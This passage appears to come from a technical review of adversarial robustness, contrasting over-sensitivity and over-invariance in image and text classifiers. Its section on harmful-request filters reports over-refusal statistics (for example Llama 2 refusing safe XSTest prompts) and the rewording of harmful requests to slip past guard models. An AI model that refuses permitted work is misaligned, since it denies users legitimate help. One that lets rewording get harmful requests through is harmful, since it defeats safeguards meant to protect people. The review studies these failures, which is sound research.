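Robustness also depended heavily on the details of the design. A network with one rotation-equivariant layer followed by standard ones had almost no robustness to PGD at larger budgets. Of the designs that mixed standard and equivariant layers, the one with separate branches for rotation and scale was the most robust on CIFAR-10. But on images with added blur, fog or similar corruption, it averaged only 3.0% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.01, compared with 7.3% for a plain network.

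These results don't directly contradict those of Kamath and colleagues, who kept the architecture fixed and widened the range of rotations in training. Wang and colleagues instead changed the architecture and built in only four orientations. An equivariant network could start out more robust than a standard one and still lose robustness when trained on a wider range of rotations.

Robustness also depends on the type of attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that rotation-equivariant networks are much less vulnerable to geometric attacks. This is expected from their design, but it is little evidence that they resist pixel noise.

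In *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning*, Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman (2026) studied which features an invariant model uses. Their classifier, designed for a quantum computer, samples an image along rings around its centre. Rotating the image moves the values around each ring, so the model can use only properties that rotation doesn't change, such as a ring's average brightness or the way brightness varies around it. The model was vulnerable mainly when it relied on the averages, which resemble the total brightness in the dot example. Removing the averages from the model's final measurement made it substantially more robust and kept it invariant to rotation. However, the attacks came from ordinary networks, and an attacker with access to the quantum model might do better.

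## Text models that miss changes of meaning

In text, a single word often shows whether a perturbation has changed the label, whereas someone usually has to look at a perturbed image to tell. A program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative should give the same answer for "the film was great" and "the film was superb", but a different one for "the film was not great". Synonym swaps therefore test for sensitivity-based errors, while negations and antonyms (words of opposite meaning) test for invariance-based errors, which language researchers often call undersensitivity.

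### What counts as a small edit

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness for text much as others define it for images, with a distance, such as the number of replaced words, and a budget ε. This makes distance-oracle misalignment easy to demonstrate. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) gives the example of a request to describe the hunting behaviour of domestic cats. Replacing "hunting" with "sleeping" makes it a different request, while replacing "describe" with "explain", an edit of the same size, barely changes it.

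The comparison with norm balls fails at the smallest budgets. Changing each pixel of an image by at most 1/255 doesn't change what the image shows, but adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. For many sentences, any word-level budget above zero therefore allows edits that change the meaning.

Researchers therefore often list the allowed edits instead of limiting their size. A list of synonyms can allow ten substitutions that preserve a sentence's meaning and exclude a single one that changes it, which no limit on the number of changed words can do. If the list contains only true synonyms, a model can give the same answer for every allowed edit and still respond correctly to every negation. Any conflict between these two goals must then come from how the model learns, because the goals themselves are compatible.

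### Questions cut down to a word or two

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted words to see how much of a question a model needs. Let $f(y|x)$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer $y$ to input $x$. The importance of word $i$ is the amount by which this probability falls without it:

$$g(x_i\,|\,x)=f(y\,|\,x)-f(y\,|\,x_{-i}).$$

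Input reduction deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the remaining words, and repeats as long as the model's answer stays the same. Feng and colleagues tracked up to five partly reduced versions at once to find even shorter inputs.

They applied this to three tasks. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by selecting words from a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. In VQA, it answers questions about pictures. They reduced the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The reduced inputs averaged 2.3 words on SQuAD, 1.5 on SNLI and 2.3 on VQA.

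People did much worse with the reduced inputs. Their score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on SQuAD and from 76.1 to 40.6 on VQA. On SNLI they still chose the right relation 47% of the time on average. Guessing would give 33%, so some of the shortened hypotheses kept a little information.

A question reduced to "did" has no right answer, so it falls outside the definition of an invariance-based adversarial example, just as an image of noise does. The intermediate steps of input reduction are more informative. One paragraph gave the places where two football teams had practised, and the question was where the Broncos had. Input reduction removed "Broncos" first, which made the question impossible to answer, but the model's confidence stayed near 0.9.

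Feng and colleagues then trained the models to be uncertain about reduced inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same or rose slightly, and the average reduced SQuAD question grew to 5.0 words. People scored 51.6 on these longer reduced questions. Training on randomly shortened inputs didn't have this effect.

### Questions about something else

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) changed what reading-comprehension questions asked about. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on SQuAD2.0, which includes questions that the accompanying paragraph can't answer, so the model could reply "no answer". When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed after a Spanish attack, it correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% confidence. When Robert Oppenheimer replaced Fort Caroline in the question, it gave the same answer with 99% confidence.

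The attack replaces names with other names of the same type, or words with others of the same part of speech, up to six times. It succeeds only if the model's probability for the original answer increases. With the largest search reported for the defended and undefended models, name swaps succeeded on 54.7% of questions and part-of-speech swaps on 95%.

Many of these altered questions were faulty. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind and judged 84% of the name swaps valid, compared with 51% of the part-of-speech swaps. The rest were ungrammatical, made no sense or still had the same answer. Multiplying each attack's success rate by its share of valid questions gives about 46% for names and 48% for parts of speech, so the two attacks exposed a genuine error about equally often. Both figures are rough lower estimates, since a question with one faulty alteration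 may also have a valid one.

Adding randomly altered questions labelled "no answer" to the training data reduced the success rate of name swaps from 54.7% to 18.9%. The overall F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, stayed at 76.5. However, the score on answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2, while accuracy on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0% to 80.7%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a greater tendency to reply "no answer".

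The training also helped with names it had not included, and in a test where models could no longer choose an answer by its type alone. In that test, each training paragraph contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number, but the test paragraphs contained several. On questions about numbers, the F1 score rose from 48.0 to 58.9.

Models other than BERT had the same weakness. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2021), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, tested 12 model configurations trained on four datasets and found that they consistently struggled with edits that altered meaning.

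### Edits made by people

Automatic edits can leave the right answer unchanged by accident. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) avoided much of this problem by paying people to make the edits. Workers changed about 2,400 film reviews from positive to negative or the reverse, without making unnecessary changes. The table shows accuracy on the original and revised reviews for BERT and for a linear classifier based on word counts.

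| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

Because there are only two labels, a wrong answer on a revised review is always the original review's correct label. The linear classifier in the first row was right on 80% of the originals and wrong on 49% of the revisions, so for at least 29% of reviews it labeled the original correctly and then wrongly gave the revision the same label.

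The linear classifier associated "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. Editors who reversed a review's sentiment left such words in place, because a film's genre doesn't determine whether the reviewer liked it. These words are the text counterpart of overly-robust features, since they predict the label in the dataset but stay the same when an edit reverses it. In the combined data, they appear with both labels and no longer help predict the label. Training on the combined data lowered accuracy on original reviews by less than two points, compared with training on the same number of original reviews.

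The effect was larger on SNLI. After training on 500,000 unedited pairs, BERT scored 90.4% on unedited pairs but 54.3% when workers had rewritten the premise. A simpler network that saw only the hypothesis scored 69.0% on unedited pairs, so a model could do fairly well on them while ignoring the premise. The simpler network scored 15.4% on pairs with rewritten premises.

Failure to notice changes of meaning may not explain the whole drop in accuracy on revised texts. BERT could tell original from revised reviews 77.3% of the time, so the revisions had a recognisable style. Very small edits may also be unnecessarily narrow training data. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used looser, machine-generated rewrites, which in some settings improved sentiment classifiers more than the hand-made edits did.

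### Training against synonyms and its effect on antonyms

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested whether resistance to edits that preserve meaning makes a model worse at noticing edits that change it. None of the experiments above measured this. They call a model's sensitivity-based errors fickle and its invariance-based errors obstinate.

They used BERT and a related network, RoBERTa, on two main tasks. In MNLI, as in SNLI, the model must identify the relation between a premise and a hypothesis. In QQP, it must decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. Both attacks rank the words in an input by importance to the prediction and try replacing them with words of the same part of speech.

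- The *synonym attack* may replace any number of words with close neighbours in GloVe, a table that represents words as vectors. It succeeds if the model changes its answer.
- The *antonym attack* may replace only one word, with an antonym from the dictionary WordNet. It succeeds if the model keeps its answer.

A model judged "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" to be a duplicate of a similar question. It still did so, with 97.6% confidence, after an antonym attack replaced "difference" with "sameness". The attack skipped neutral MNLI pairs and non-duplicate questions because an antonym is unlikely to change those labels.

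Chen and colleagues used SAFER to make the models robust. It randomly replaces words with listed synonyms throughout training and can certify the resulting model's robustness. They also report results for A2T, an adversarial training method for text. The table gives the success rates of both attacks, so lower is better.

| Task and model | Attack | Ordinary | A2T | SAFER | Balanced (triplet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
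| MNLI, BERT | Antonym | 57.5% | 56.5% | 63.3% | 34.3% |
| | Synonym | 36.6% | 21.7% | 10.6% | 25.7% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | Antonym | 55.9% | 56.8% | 67.2% | 33.0% |
| | Synonym | 30.9% | 19.8% | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| QQP, BERT | Antonym | 44.9% | 36.3% | 50.1% | 16.2% |
| | Synonym | 21.2% | 14.7% | 4.8% | 15.7% |
| QQP, RoBERTa | Antonym | 40.5% | 42.4% | 46.1% | 13.0% |
| | Synonym | 18.9% | 13.0% | 4.9% | 16.9% |

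SAFER greatly reduced errors on synonyms but increased missed antonyms in all four comparisons. It did the same for BERT on two smaller tests. Smaller training batches strengthened both effects.

Chen and colleagues write that both robust training methods, SAFER and A2T, made models more vulnerable to antonyms, but their figures support this only for SAFER. With A2T, the antonym attack's success rate changed by two points or less in three comparisons and fell by almost nine in the fourth. In a test that added or removed negations, SAFER showed a tradeoff on QQP but no significant one on MNLI. The tradeoff therefore depends on the training method and the kind of edit.

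They attribute it to distance-oracle misalignment, since a sentence with one antonym can be closer to the original than a sentence with several synonyms. But SAFER allows only the edits on its list, which can include a distant edit and leave out a closer one. If the list held only true synonyms, SAFER would never train a model to ignore an antonym. The result would then resemble the one on MNIST, where networks trained at a budget of 0.2 also became too stable under larger changes that altered the digit.

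A simpler explanation is that the list contains mistakes. Chen and colleagues point out that replacing "race" with "competition" in "the whole race of human kind" changes the meaning. Training on such a pair with the old label directly teaches the model over-invariance. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Balanced adversarial training (BAT) adds a contrastive loss, which pulls the network's internal representations of some inputs together and pushes others apart. Let $x_f$ be a version of $x$ with synonyms and $x_o$ one with an antonym, and let $d$ be the distance between two representations, from 0 to 1. The pairwise version adds

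$$\alpha\,d(x,x_f)+\beta\max\big(0,\;m-d(x,x_o)\big)$$

to the ordinary training loss. The weights α and β set the importance of each part, and $m$ is the distance at which the antonym version counts as far enough away. The triplet version compares the two distances directly and adds a multiple of

$$\max\big(0,\;d(x,x_f)+m-d(x,x_o)\big).$$

Suppose the synonym version is 0.1 away from the original and the antonym version is 0.3 away. With $m=1$, the value Chen and colleagues chose, the triplet term is $0.1+1-0.3=0.8$. The term reaches zero only when the synonym version coincides with the original and the antonym version is as far away as possible.

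BAT reduced both kinds of error compared with ordinary training and hardly changed accuracy, which went from 84.0% to 84.7% for BERT on MNLI. SAFER still resisted synonym attacks much better, so BAT was a better compromise but did not match the best result for each kind of error. Raising α also made antonym attacks more successful, and raising β made synonym attacks slightly more successful.

No one labelled the altered sentences in these tests. Chen and colleagues say that antonyms usually change the meaning, but they give an example where the relation between the sentences stays the same. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies that some outdoor activity is in order, and it still does when "bad" replaces "great". On such pairs, the test counts a correct answer as a failure, and BAT trains the model to separate sentences that should have the same label. Some of BAT's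 improvement on antonyms could therefore come from new sensitivity-based errors.

### Negations and altered riddles since 2025

Much larger language models still miss short edits. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that when a question contains a negation, recent open and closed models repeat the original answer in 37–71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. Specialised components inside the models suppress "Madrid" and promote an alternative such as "Paris", and the error occurs when the suppression is too weak. Training the models to shift their predictions more when they were more confident in the original answer reduced these failures and damaged general abilities less than standard fine-tuning did.

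Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, give a somewhat different account of two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found some suppression, but the models relied more on building a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" favours liquids and solids. Attention in the late layers then promoted a shortcut that overrode this representation, so the models processed the negation but failed to use the result. Disabling that attention greatly improved accuracy.

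Such errors matter more when the negated sentence is a prohibition. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation.

Models can also miss changes to familiar problems. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared well-known kinds of riddles with altered versions that contain no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.8% of the riddles correctly but only 30.1% of the altered versions. Its errors often came from inventing a clever solution where a plain one would do. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well on the riddles (97.8%) but answered 91.1% of the altered versions correctly, about three times Claude's share. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 96.8% on the riddles and 48.3% on the altered versions. In *How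 reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), several models gave the famous answer "switch" to a version of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about three doors, in which switching is wrong.

These models may have seen the original puzzles many times in training, which could explain their errors even if they weren't trained for robustness. When *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday reasoning problems so that the right answer changed, people and models made similar mistakes. The true label in such tests therefore has to come from the logic of the problem, since a quick majority vote of people could be wrong.

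Language models also make the opposite error, changing their answers when the meaning stays the same. *perturber* (2026) gives examples of science questions where edits that look like accidents turn right answers into wrong ones, though a separate model judged the meaning unchanged. In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), writing numbers in a different format changed 63.1% of Mistral-7B's answers.

A model that changes its answer after a negation may be reacting to the new wording rather than the new meaning. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing the edit being studied with a control, a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. If the model changes its answer equally often after both, the test gives no evidence that it responded to the change in meaning.

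### Filters for harmful requests

A chat model that refuses harmful requests acts as a classifier with two labels, as does a guard model that screens requests for it. Both should keep the same label when a harmful request is reworded, because people may disguise a request this way. But they should change the label when an edit makes the request harmless.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). It also contains 200 unsafe prompts made by minimally editing the safe ones, for example by replacing the process with a person. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts about violence or crime in a safe setting, such as building a weapon in the video game Minecraft.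 Mistral's 7B model refused almost no safe prompts but complied with even the most unsafe ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts and all but one of the unsafe ones.

Röttger and colleagues attribute false refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. This behaviour is also over-invariance, because the refusal persists when an unsafe prompt is changed into a safe one. For example, a filter that reacts only to "kill" gives the same answer whether the target is a person or a Python process.

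Later studies of safety training have used the same prompts. The table includes results for two models before and after training, and for a third after training only.

| Model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Transformer, base model | 5.2% | 42.0% |
| Safe Transformer, trained | 68% | 99.5% |
| PsychoSafe, base model | above 3.6% | 59.0% |
| PsychoSafe, trained | 3.6% | 17.0% |
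| Training on a fixed refusal | 9.2% | 76.0% |

*Safe Transformer* (2026) adds an internal safety switch that the network sets after reading a prompt. The trained model answered only one of the 200 unsafe prompts, but it also refused 170 safe ones. Each unsafe prompt is paired with at most two safe prompts, so for at least 168 of those 170 the model also refused the unsafe counterpart. The base model answered 116 unsafe prompts, and for at least 103 of them it also answered a safe counterpart. Training therefore replaced many pairs in which the model answered both prompts with pairs in which it refused both, and in both cases the model failed to distinguish the safe prompt from the unsafe one.

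*PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a model to refuse in a psychologically informed way. This lowered false refusals but made the model answer far more of the unsafe contrasts, perhaps because its training hadn't covered their topics. Testing only the safe prompts would have made the change look like an improvement. The last row of the table comes from *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026).

The rows are hard to compare because papers count refusals differently. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) measured one model's refusals of unsafe prompts in two ways. Matching the opening words of each reply gave a refusal rate of 53.5%, while WildGuard, a model that judges the whole reply, gave 97.5%. The paper also reports that a safety method applied to another model, Dream, lowered refusals of safe prompts by 35 percentage points but raised harmful replies to unsafe prompts from 0% to 6.9%.

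This kind of tradeoff is not inevitable. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that leaving explicit refusal statements out of the training responses reduced false refusals, with comparable safety on four sets of harmful or disguised requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the idea of counterfactual edits to training a guard model. It pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that have a legitimate purpose but keep the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, so the guard model can't rely on vocabulary alone. The model could still learn any other regular difference in wording between the harmful and harmless prompts, as BERT did with the revised film reviews.

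Training a filter to ignore rewording carries the opposite risk. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guard models to judge paraphrases consistently, because the safety labels these models assign can flip when only the style changes. A language model writes the paraphrases and then checks that they keep the original meaning. On a standard benchmark, over 90% of the pairs this checker rated highly similar really were, so as many as one in ten accepted paraphrases might differ in meaning. If a difference makes a request harmless, the training teaches the filter to overlook it, as adversarial training can do with digits.

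A model that misses changes of meaning could still score well on a test made only of paraphrases. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) uses groups of harmless paraphrases to find requests that a model accepts in one wording and refuses in another, which measures sensitivity to wording. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) instead uses 1,539 prompts that a model should refuse and 1,539 related ones that it should answer, and reports the two refusal rates separately.

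## Training methods that aim at both kinds of error

Balanced training for text uses lists of synonyms and antonyms to decide which edits should keep a label. Images have no such lists, and ordinary adversarial training gives every perturbed image within the perturbation budget the original image's label. To reduce both kinds of error, a method needs a better way to decide which perturbed images should keep their label, and the most direct way is to ask people.

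### Asking people for the labels

Rauter and colleagues retrained their MNIST network on the 500 altered digits, labelling each with the answer people had given most often. In a second version, each image kept the label of the digit it started from. The last column of the table shows how often the network agreed with people on the 100 hand-made images.

| Training | Unmodified digits | Under PGD at 0.3 | Hand-made images |
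|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then human-labelled images | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then human-labelled images | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| PGD and human-labelled images together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Ordinary, then images with starting labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, then images with starting labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

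Compared with adversarial training alone, training on both kinds of example together lowered accuracy under PGD by ten points and raised it on the hand-made images by 13. Training on them one after the other worked less well. The adversarially trained network lost much of its resistance to PGD after further training on only the human-labelled images. Kamath and colleagues had the same problem with rotations and pixel noise.

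Keeping the starting labels did the most damage, since it trains the network to make invariance-based errors. The ordinary network did no better than guessing even on unmodified digits. The adversarially trained network still classified 92.0% of unmodified digits correctly, but its agreement with people on the hand-made images fell from 57.9% to 28.0%. A general loss of accuracy can't explain most of that fall, so the network had probably become more over-invariant.

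No version did better than the ordinary network's 80.0% on the hand-made images. The human labels recovered only part of what adversarial training had lost. Each robustness figure also rests on just 100 images, so a score of 71% could easily be off by nine points. Stopping the joint training after 923 iterations gave 87% under PGD and 76% on the hand-made images, but Rauter and colleagues seem to have chosen that stopping point using the test scores, which would make both figures optimistic.

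Even so, this is one of the few defences evaluated on both kinds of error. Rauter and colleagues point out that Jacobsen and colleagues never reported how their independence cross-entropy loss affects robustness to ordinary perturbations.

Collecting 500 labels is easy, but people can't label every new image that PGD produces at each step of training. Most other methods therefore use a network instead of human labellers.

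### Letting a network choose the labels

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's helper-based adversarial training (HAT) adds images from beyond the perturbation budget and gives them new labels. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022), it doubles the perturbation that PGD has found:

$$x_{\text{helper}} = x + 2\,(x_{\text{PGD}}-x).$$

With a budget of 8/255, the helper image can be 16/255 away from the original. HAT uses a network trained only on clean images to label this image with the class that the perturbation reaches most easily, as *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) explains. The label discourages the robust network from extending the original class further than the budget requires. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) found that larger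 training budgets do cause this overextension, with the region around some examples reaching into areas that contain natural images of other classes.

HAT's weakness is that it labels helper images with a network trained only on clean images. Perturbations that people can barely see change such a network's predictions, so it may label a helper image as a deer when people still see a frog. Training on that label would train the robust network to make a sensitivity-based error.

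Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, tried to treat label-preserving and label-changing perturbations separately. They aimed for robustness to perturbations of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, twice the usual budget. At that size, some perturbed images still look like the original, while others begin to look like something else. The table shows the effect of doubling the perturbation budget used in training for four existing methods. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) is a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training, and FAT (friendly adversarial training) stops its attacks early.

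| Method | Clean accuracy, trained at 8/255 | Clean accuracy, trained at 16/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255, trained at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255, trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.12% | 64.93% | 15.77% | 26.73% |
| TRADES | 80.53% | 75.30% | 19.27% | 10.10% |
| AWP | 80.47% | 71.63% | 19.66% | 15.92% |
| FAT | 84.36% | 75.27% | 15.18% | 22.93% |

All four lost between 5 and 16 points of clean accuracy. TRADES and AWP also became less robust at 16/255, the perturbation size now used in training. Addepalli and colleagues blame conflicting labels, and show a perturbed image of a frog that looks partly like a deer but is still labelled "frog". Optimisation may also contribute, since earlier work they cite found that the training loss stops improving very early at large perturbation budgets.

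Their own method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT), works as follows when the maximum budget is 16/255.

1. Use a budget of 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then raise it steadily until it reaches 16/255 in the last epoch.
2. While the budget is below 12/255, train much as TRADES does.
3. From 12/255 onwards, alternate between a label-preserving attack and a label-changing one.

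The label-preserving attack looks for an image $x'$ that the network misclassifies but that still looks like the original. It maximises

$$L(x',y)-\lambda\,\text{LPIPS}(x,x'),$$

where $L$ is the classification loss and LPIPS is the learned measure of how different two images look. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1. Training still pulls the prediction on $x'$ towards the prediction on $x$.

The label-changing attack is PGD without the LPIPS term. It runs at a reference budget of at least 16/255, which gives an image $\hat x$, and then shrinks the perturbation to the current budget. The target for the shrunken version is a mixture of two of the network's own predictions:

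$$\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)f(\hat x).$$

Here $f$ is the full list of class probabilities, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.8. If the network assigns the clean image probabilities of 90% for frog and 5% for deer, and assigns $\hat x$ 20% for frog and 70% for deer, then the target at $\alpha=0.8$ is 76% frog and 18% deer.

The mixture softens the old label but doesn't reverse it when the network classifies the clean image confidently. At $\alpha=0.8$, the target can favour the deer only if the probabilities of "frog" and "deer" on the clean image differ by less than 25 percentage points. Otherwise, OA-AT still trains the network to answer "frog", however much the perturbed image looks like a deer. If the network is already over-invariant, it doesn't recognise the deer, so $f(\hat x)$ also favours "frog" and the mixture doesn't correct the label.

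The same difficulty affects the LPIPS term. LPIPS compares the internal activations that two images produce in a network, usually an ordinary AlexNet. Addepalli and colleagues found that AlexNet did not separate label-preserving from label-changing images, so they instead used a running average of the network being trained. Without human labels for this comparison, they counted attacks on an ordinary network as label-preserving and attacks on a robust one as label-changing, which is reasonable on average but can be wrong for a particular image. They also proved that some value of λ always makes the attack label-preserving. The proof assumes that any change in the true label causes a large change in the robust network's features, and an over-invariant network can violate that assumption.

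### What the separation achieved

On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, a larger network, OA-AT was more robust than AWP at almost the same clean accuracy (85.32% for OA-AT and 85.36% for AWP). Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 58.04%, compared with 56.17% for AWP. At 16/255, OA-AT reached 35.31% and AWP 30.87% under the Square and RayS attacks, which query the model without using gradients. Addepalli and colleagues chose these attacks because they regard the resulting perturbations as label-preserving. Gradient-based attacks on robust networks tend to add features of another class to the image.

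Their ablations on a ResNet-18 show where the improvement in clean accuracy came from. The last two columns use a strong gradient-based attack.

| Version | Clean | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% |
| Without LPIPS | 78.47% | 50.60% | 24.05% |
| Without mixed targets | 79.29% | 50.60% | 23.65% |
| Without either | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% |
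| Without either, budget fixed at 16/255 | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% |

Gradually raising the budget accounts for 5.5 of the 8.6 points between the bottom row and the top row, and treating the two kinds of perturbation separately accounts for only 3.1. The separate treatment also lowered robust accuracy at 16/255 by about two points. This drop could be an improvement, if the attack changed what the affected images show and the network was right to change its answer, but it could equally be an ordinary loss of robustness.

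Addepalli and colleagues offer indirect evidence from image contrast. If an object differs from its background by less than 32/255 in brightness, a perturbation of 16/255 can erase it by darkening one and brightening the other. A high-contrast object remains visible under the same perturbation. In their examples, low-contrast images started to look like other classes at budgets that left high-contrast ones recognisable, and OA-AT's advantage over AWP was larger on high-contrast test images. We would expect a larger advantage there if OA-AT had learned to resist mainly label-preserving changes.

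A direct test would compare the network's labels with people's labels on images whose label has changed. Addepalli and colleagues list agreement on such images among the ideal goals of a defence, but they set it aside because labelling the images was impractical. They therefore did not use human labels to test OA-AT's sensitivity to label-changing images, and its published scores cannot show whether it is less over-invariant than AWP. They also treated a perturbation budget of 8/255 as safe for every CIFAR-10 image, but Bartoldson and colleagues later judged 7.3% of attacked test images invalid at that budget.

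Later methods have continued to soften labels. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* describes KD-AT-Auto, which treats the original labels as noisy for perturbed images and mixes them with the robust model's own predictions. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) softens each label in proportion to how hard the example is. It builds on label smoothing, which in a ten-class task might give the correct class 0.91 and every other class 0.01. This makes the network less certain about a frog that has come to look like a deer, but the label still gives "deer" and "truck" the same probability.

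### A perturbation budget for each image

Another approach keeps the original labels but shrinks the perturbation budget for images whose true class could change within it. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) argue that a fixed budget of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images and needlessly small for others. Ideally, each image would have the largest budget that cannot turn it into an image of another class. That budget is unknown, so their algorithm adjusts each image's budget during training. Once per epoch, it attacks each image at its current budget and at a slightly larger one.

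- If the larger attack fails to change the network's answer, the budget grows.
- If only the larger attack succeeds, the budget stays the same.
- If both succeed, the budget shrinks.

The first few epochs use a fixed budget because an untrained network is so easy to fool that every budget would shrink towards zero. Training uses an image unperturbed if the network already misclassifies it.

On CIFAR-10 this raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 83.20% to 87.26%, while its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 fell only from 42.36% to 41.16%. The tradeoff was less favourable on ImageNet. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 under attacks that targeted a randomly chosen wrong class.

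| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 16/255 | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| Budget for each image | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

The adaptive network did better on perturbations up to 8/255 and worse on larger ones. If the larger perturbations changed many true labels, some of its extra "errors" at 16/255 would be correct answers, but no one labelled the perturbed images to check.

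The rule sets budgets using the network's answers rather than the oracle's. In the earlier example with two numbers, the shifted classifier puts its boundary 0.6 away from the positive examples, whose true label changes after only 0.3. An attack of 0.5 would fail to change the classifier's answer, so the rule would keep raising the budget towards 0.6. The more over-invariant a network is, the larger the budgets it receives. In practice, the budgets had some relation to what people see. Judging from selected examples, Balaji and colleagues found that images with small budgets often looked ambiguous and turned into another class at 16/255, while those with large budgets stayed clear.

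MMA, a method from about the same time, sets each image's budget to the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify that image. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that MMA was no more robust than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. The paper proposes preset formulas that give much larger budgets to images on which the network is already robust. These formulas avoid the search for each budget, but they could make over-invariance worse, since a network can be robust around an image because it ignores a feature that matters to the image's class.

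*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the images nearest the network's boundary, defined as those that an attack of just 0.8/255 could cause it to misclassify. Shrinking the training perturbations for these images hardly changed a CIFAR-10 network's robustness and improved its clean accuracy. Doing the same for the other images greatly reduced robustness. One likely reason for the difference is that the network would probably misclassify images so close to the boundary under an 8/255 attack however it trained on them, so shrinking their perturbations loses little robustness.

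They combine the smaller budgets with a second goal, which is that a network's features should move in proportion to the perturbation even while its answer stays the same. If $h(x)$ is the activations at some layer and Δ is the full perturbation, then for any fraction μ between 0 and 1,

$$h(x+\mu\Delta)-h(x)=\mu\,\big(h(x+\Delta)-h(x)\big).$$

Half the perturbation should move the features half as far. One training method approximates this by blending two perturbed copies of an image and training the classifier to give the blend a prediction that matches the predictions for the clean copies, blended in the same proportions.

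This version of ReBAT, an existing method, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 82.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.65%. The training objective discourages the network from giving different images the same features, but the method still trains it to give a constant answer within the perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues report clean and robust accuracy but no test on images whose label has changed.

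### A distance closer to what people see

The methods so far mostly keep the $\ell_\infty$ norm and adjust the labels or the budget. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replace the norm itself. They want a model to resist every change that people can't see, whether it is noise, a slight warp or a shift in colour. No formula describes that set, so they approximate it with LPIPS. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of all of a network's activations on $x$, rescaled so that no layer dominates, the distance is

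$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2.$$

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with this distance in place of the norm. The activations can come from a separate AlexNet or from the network being trained.

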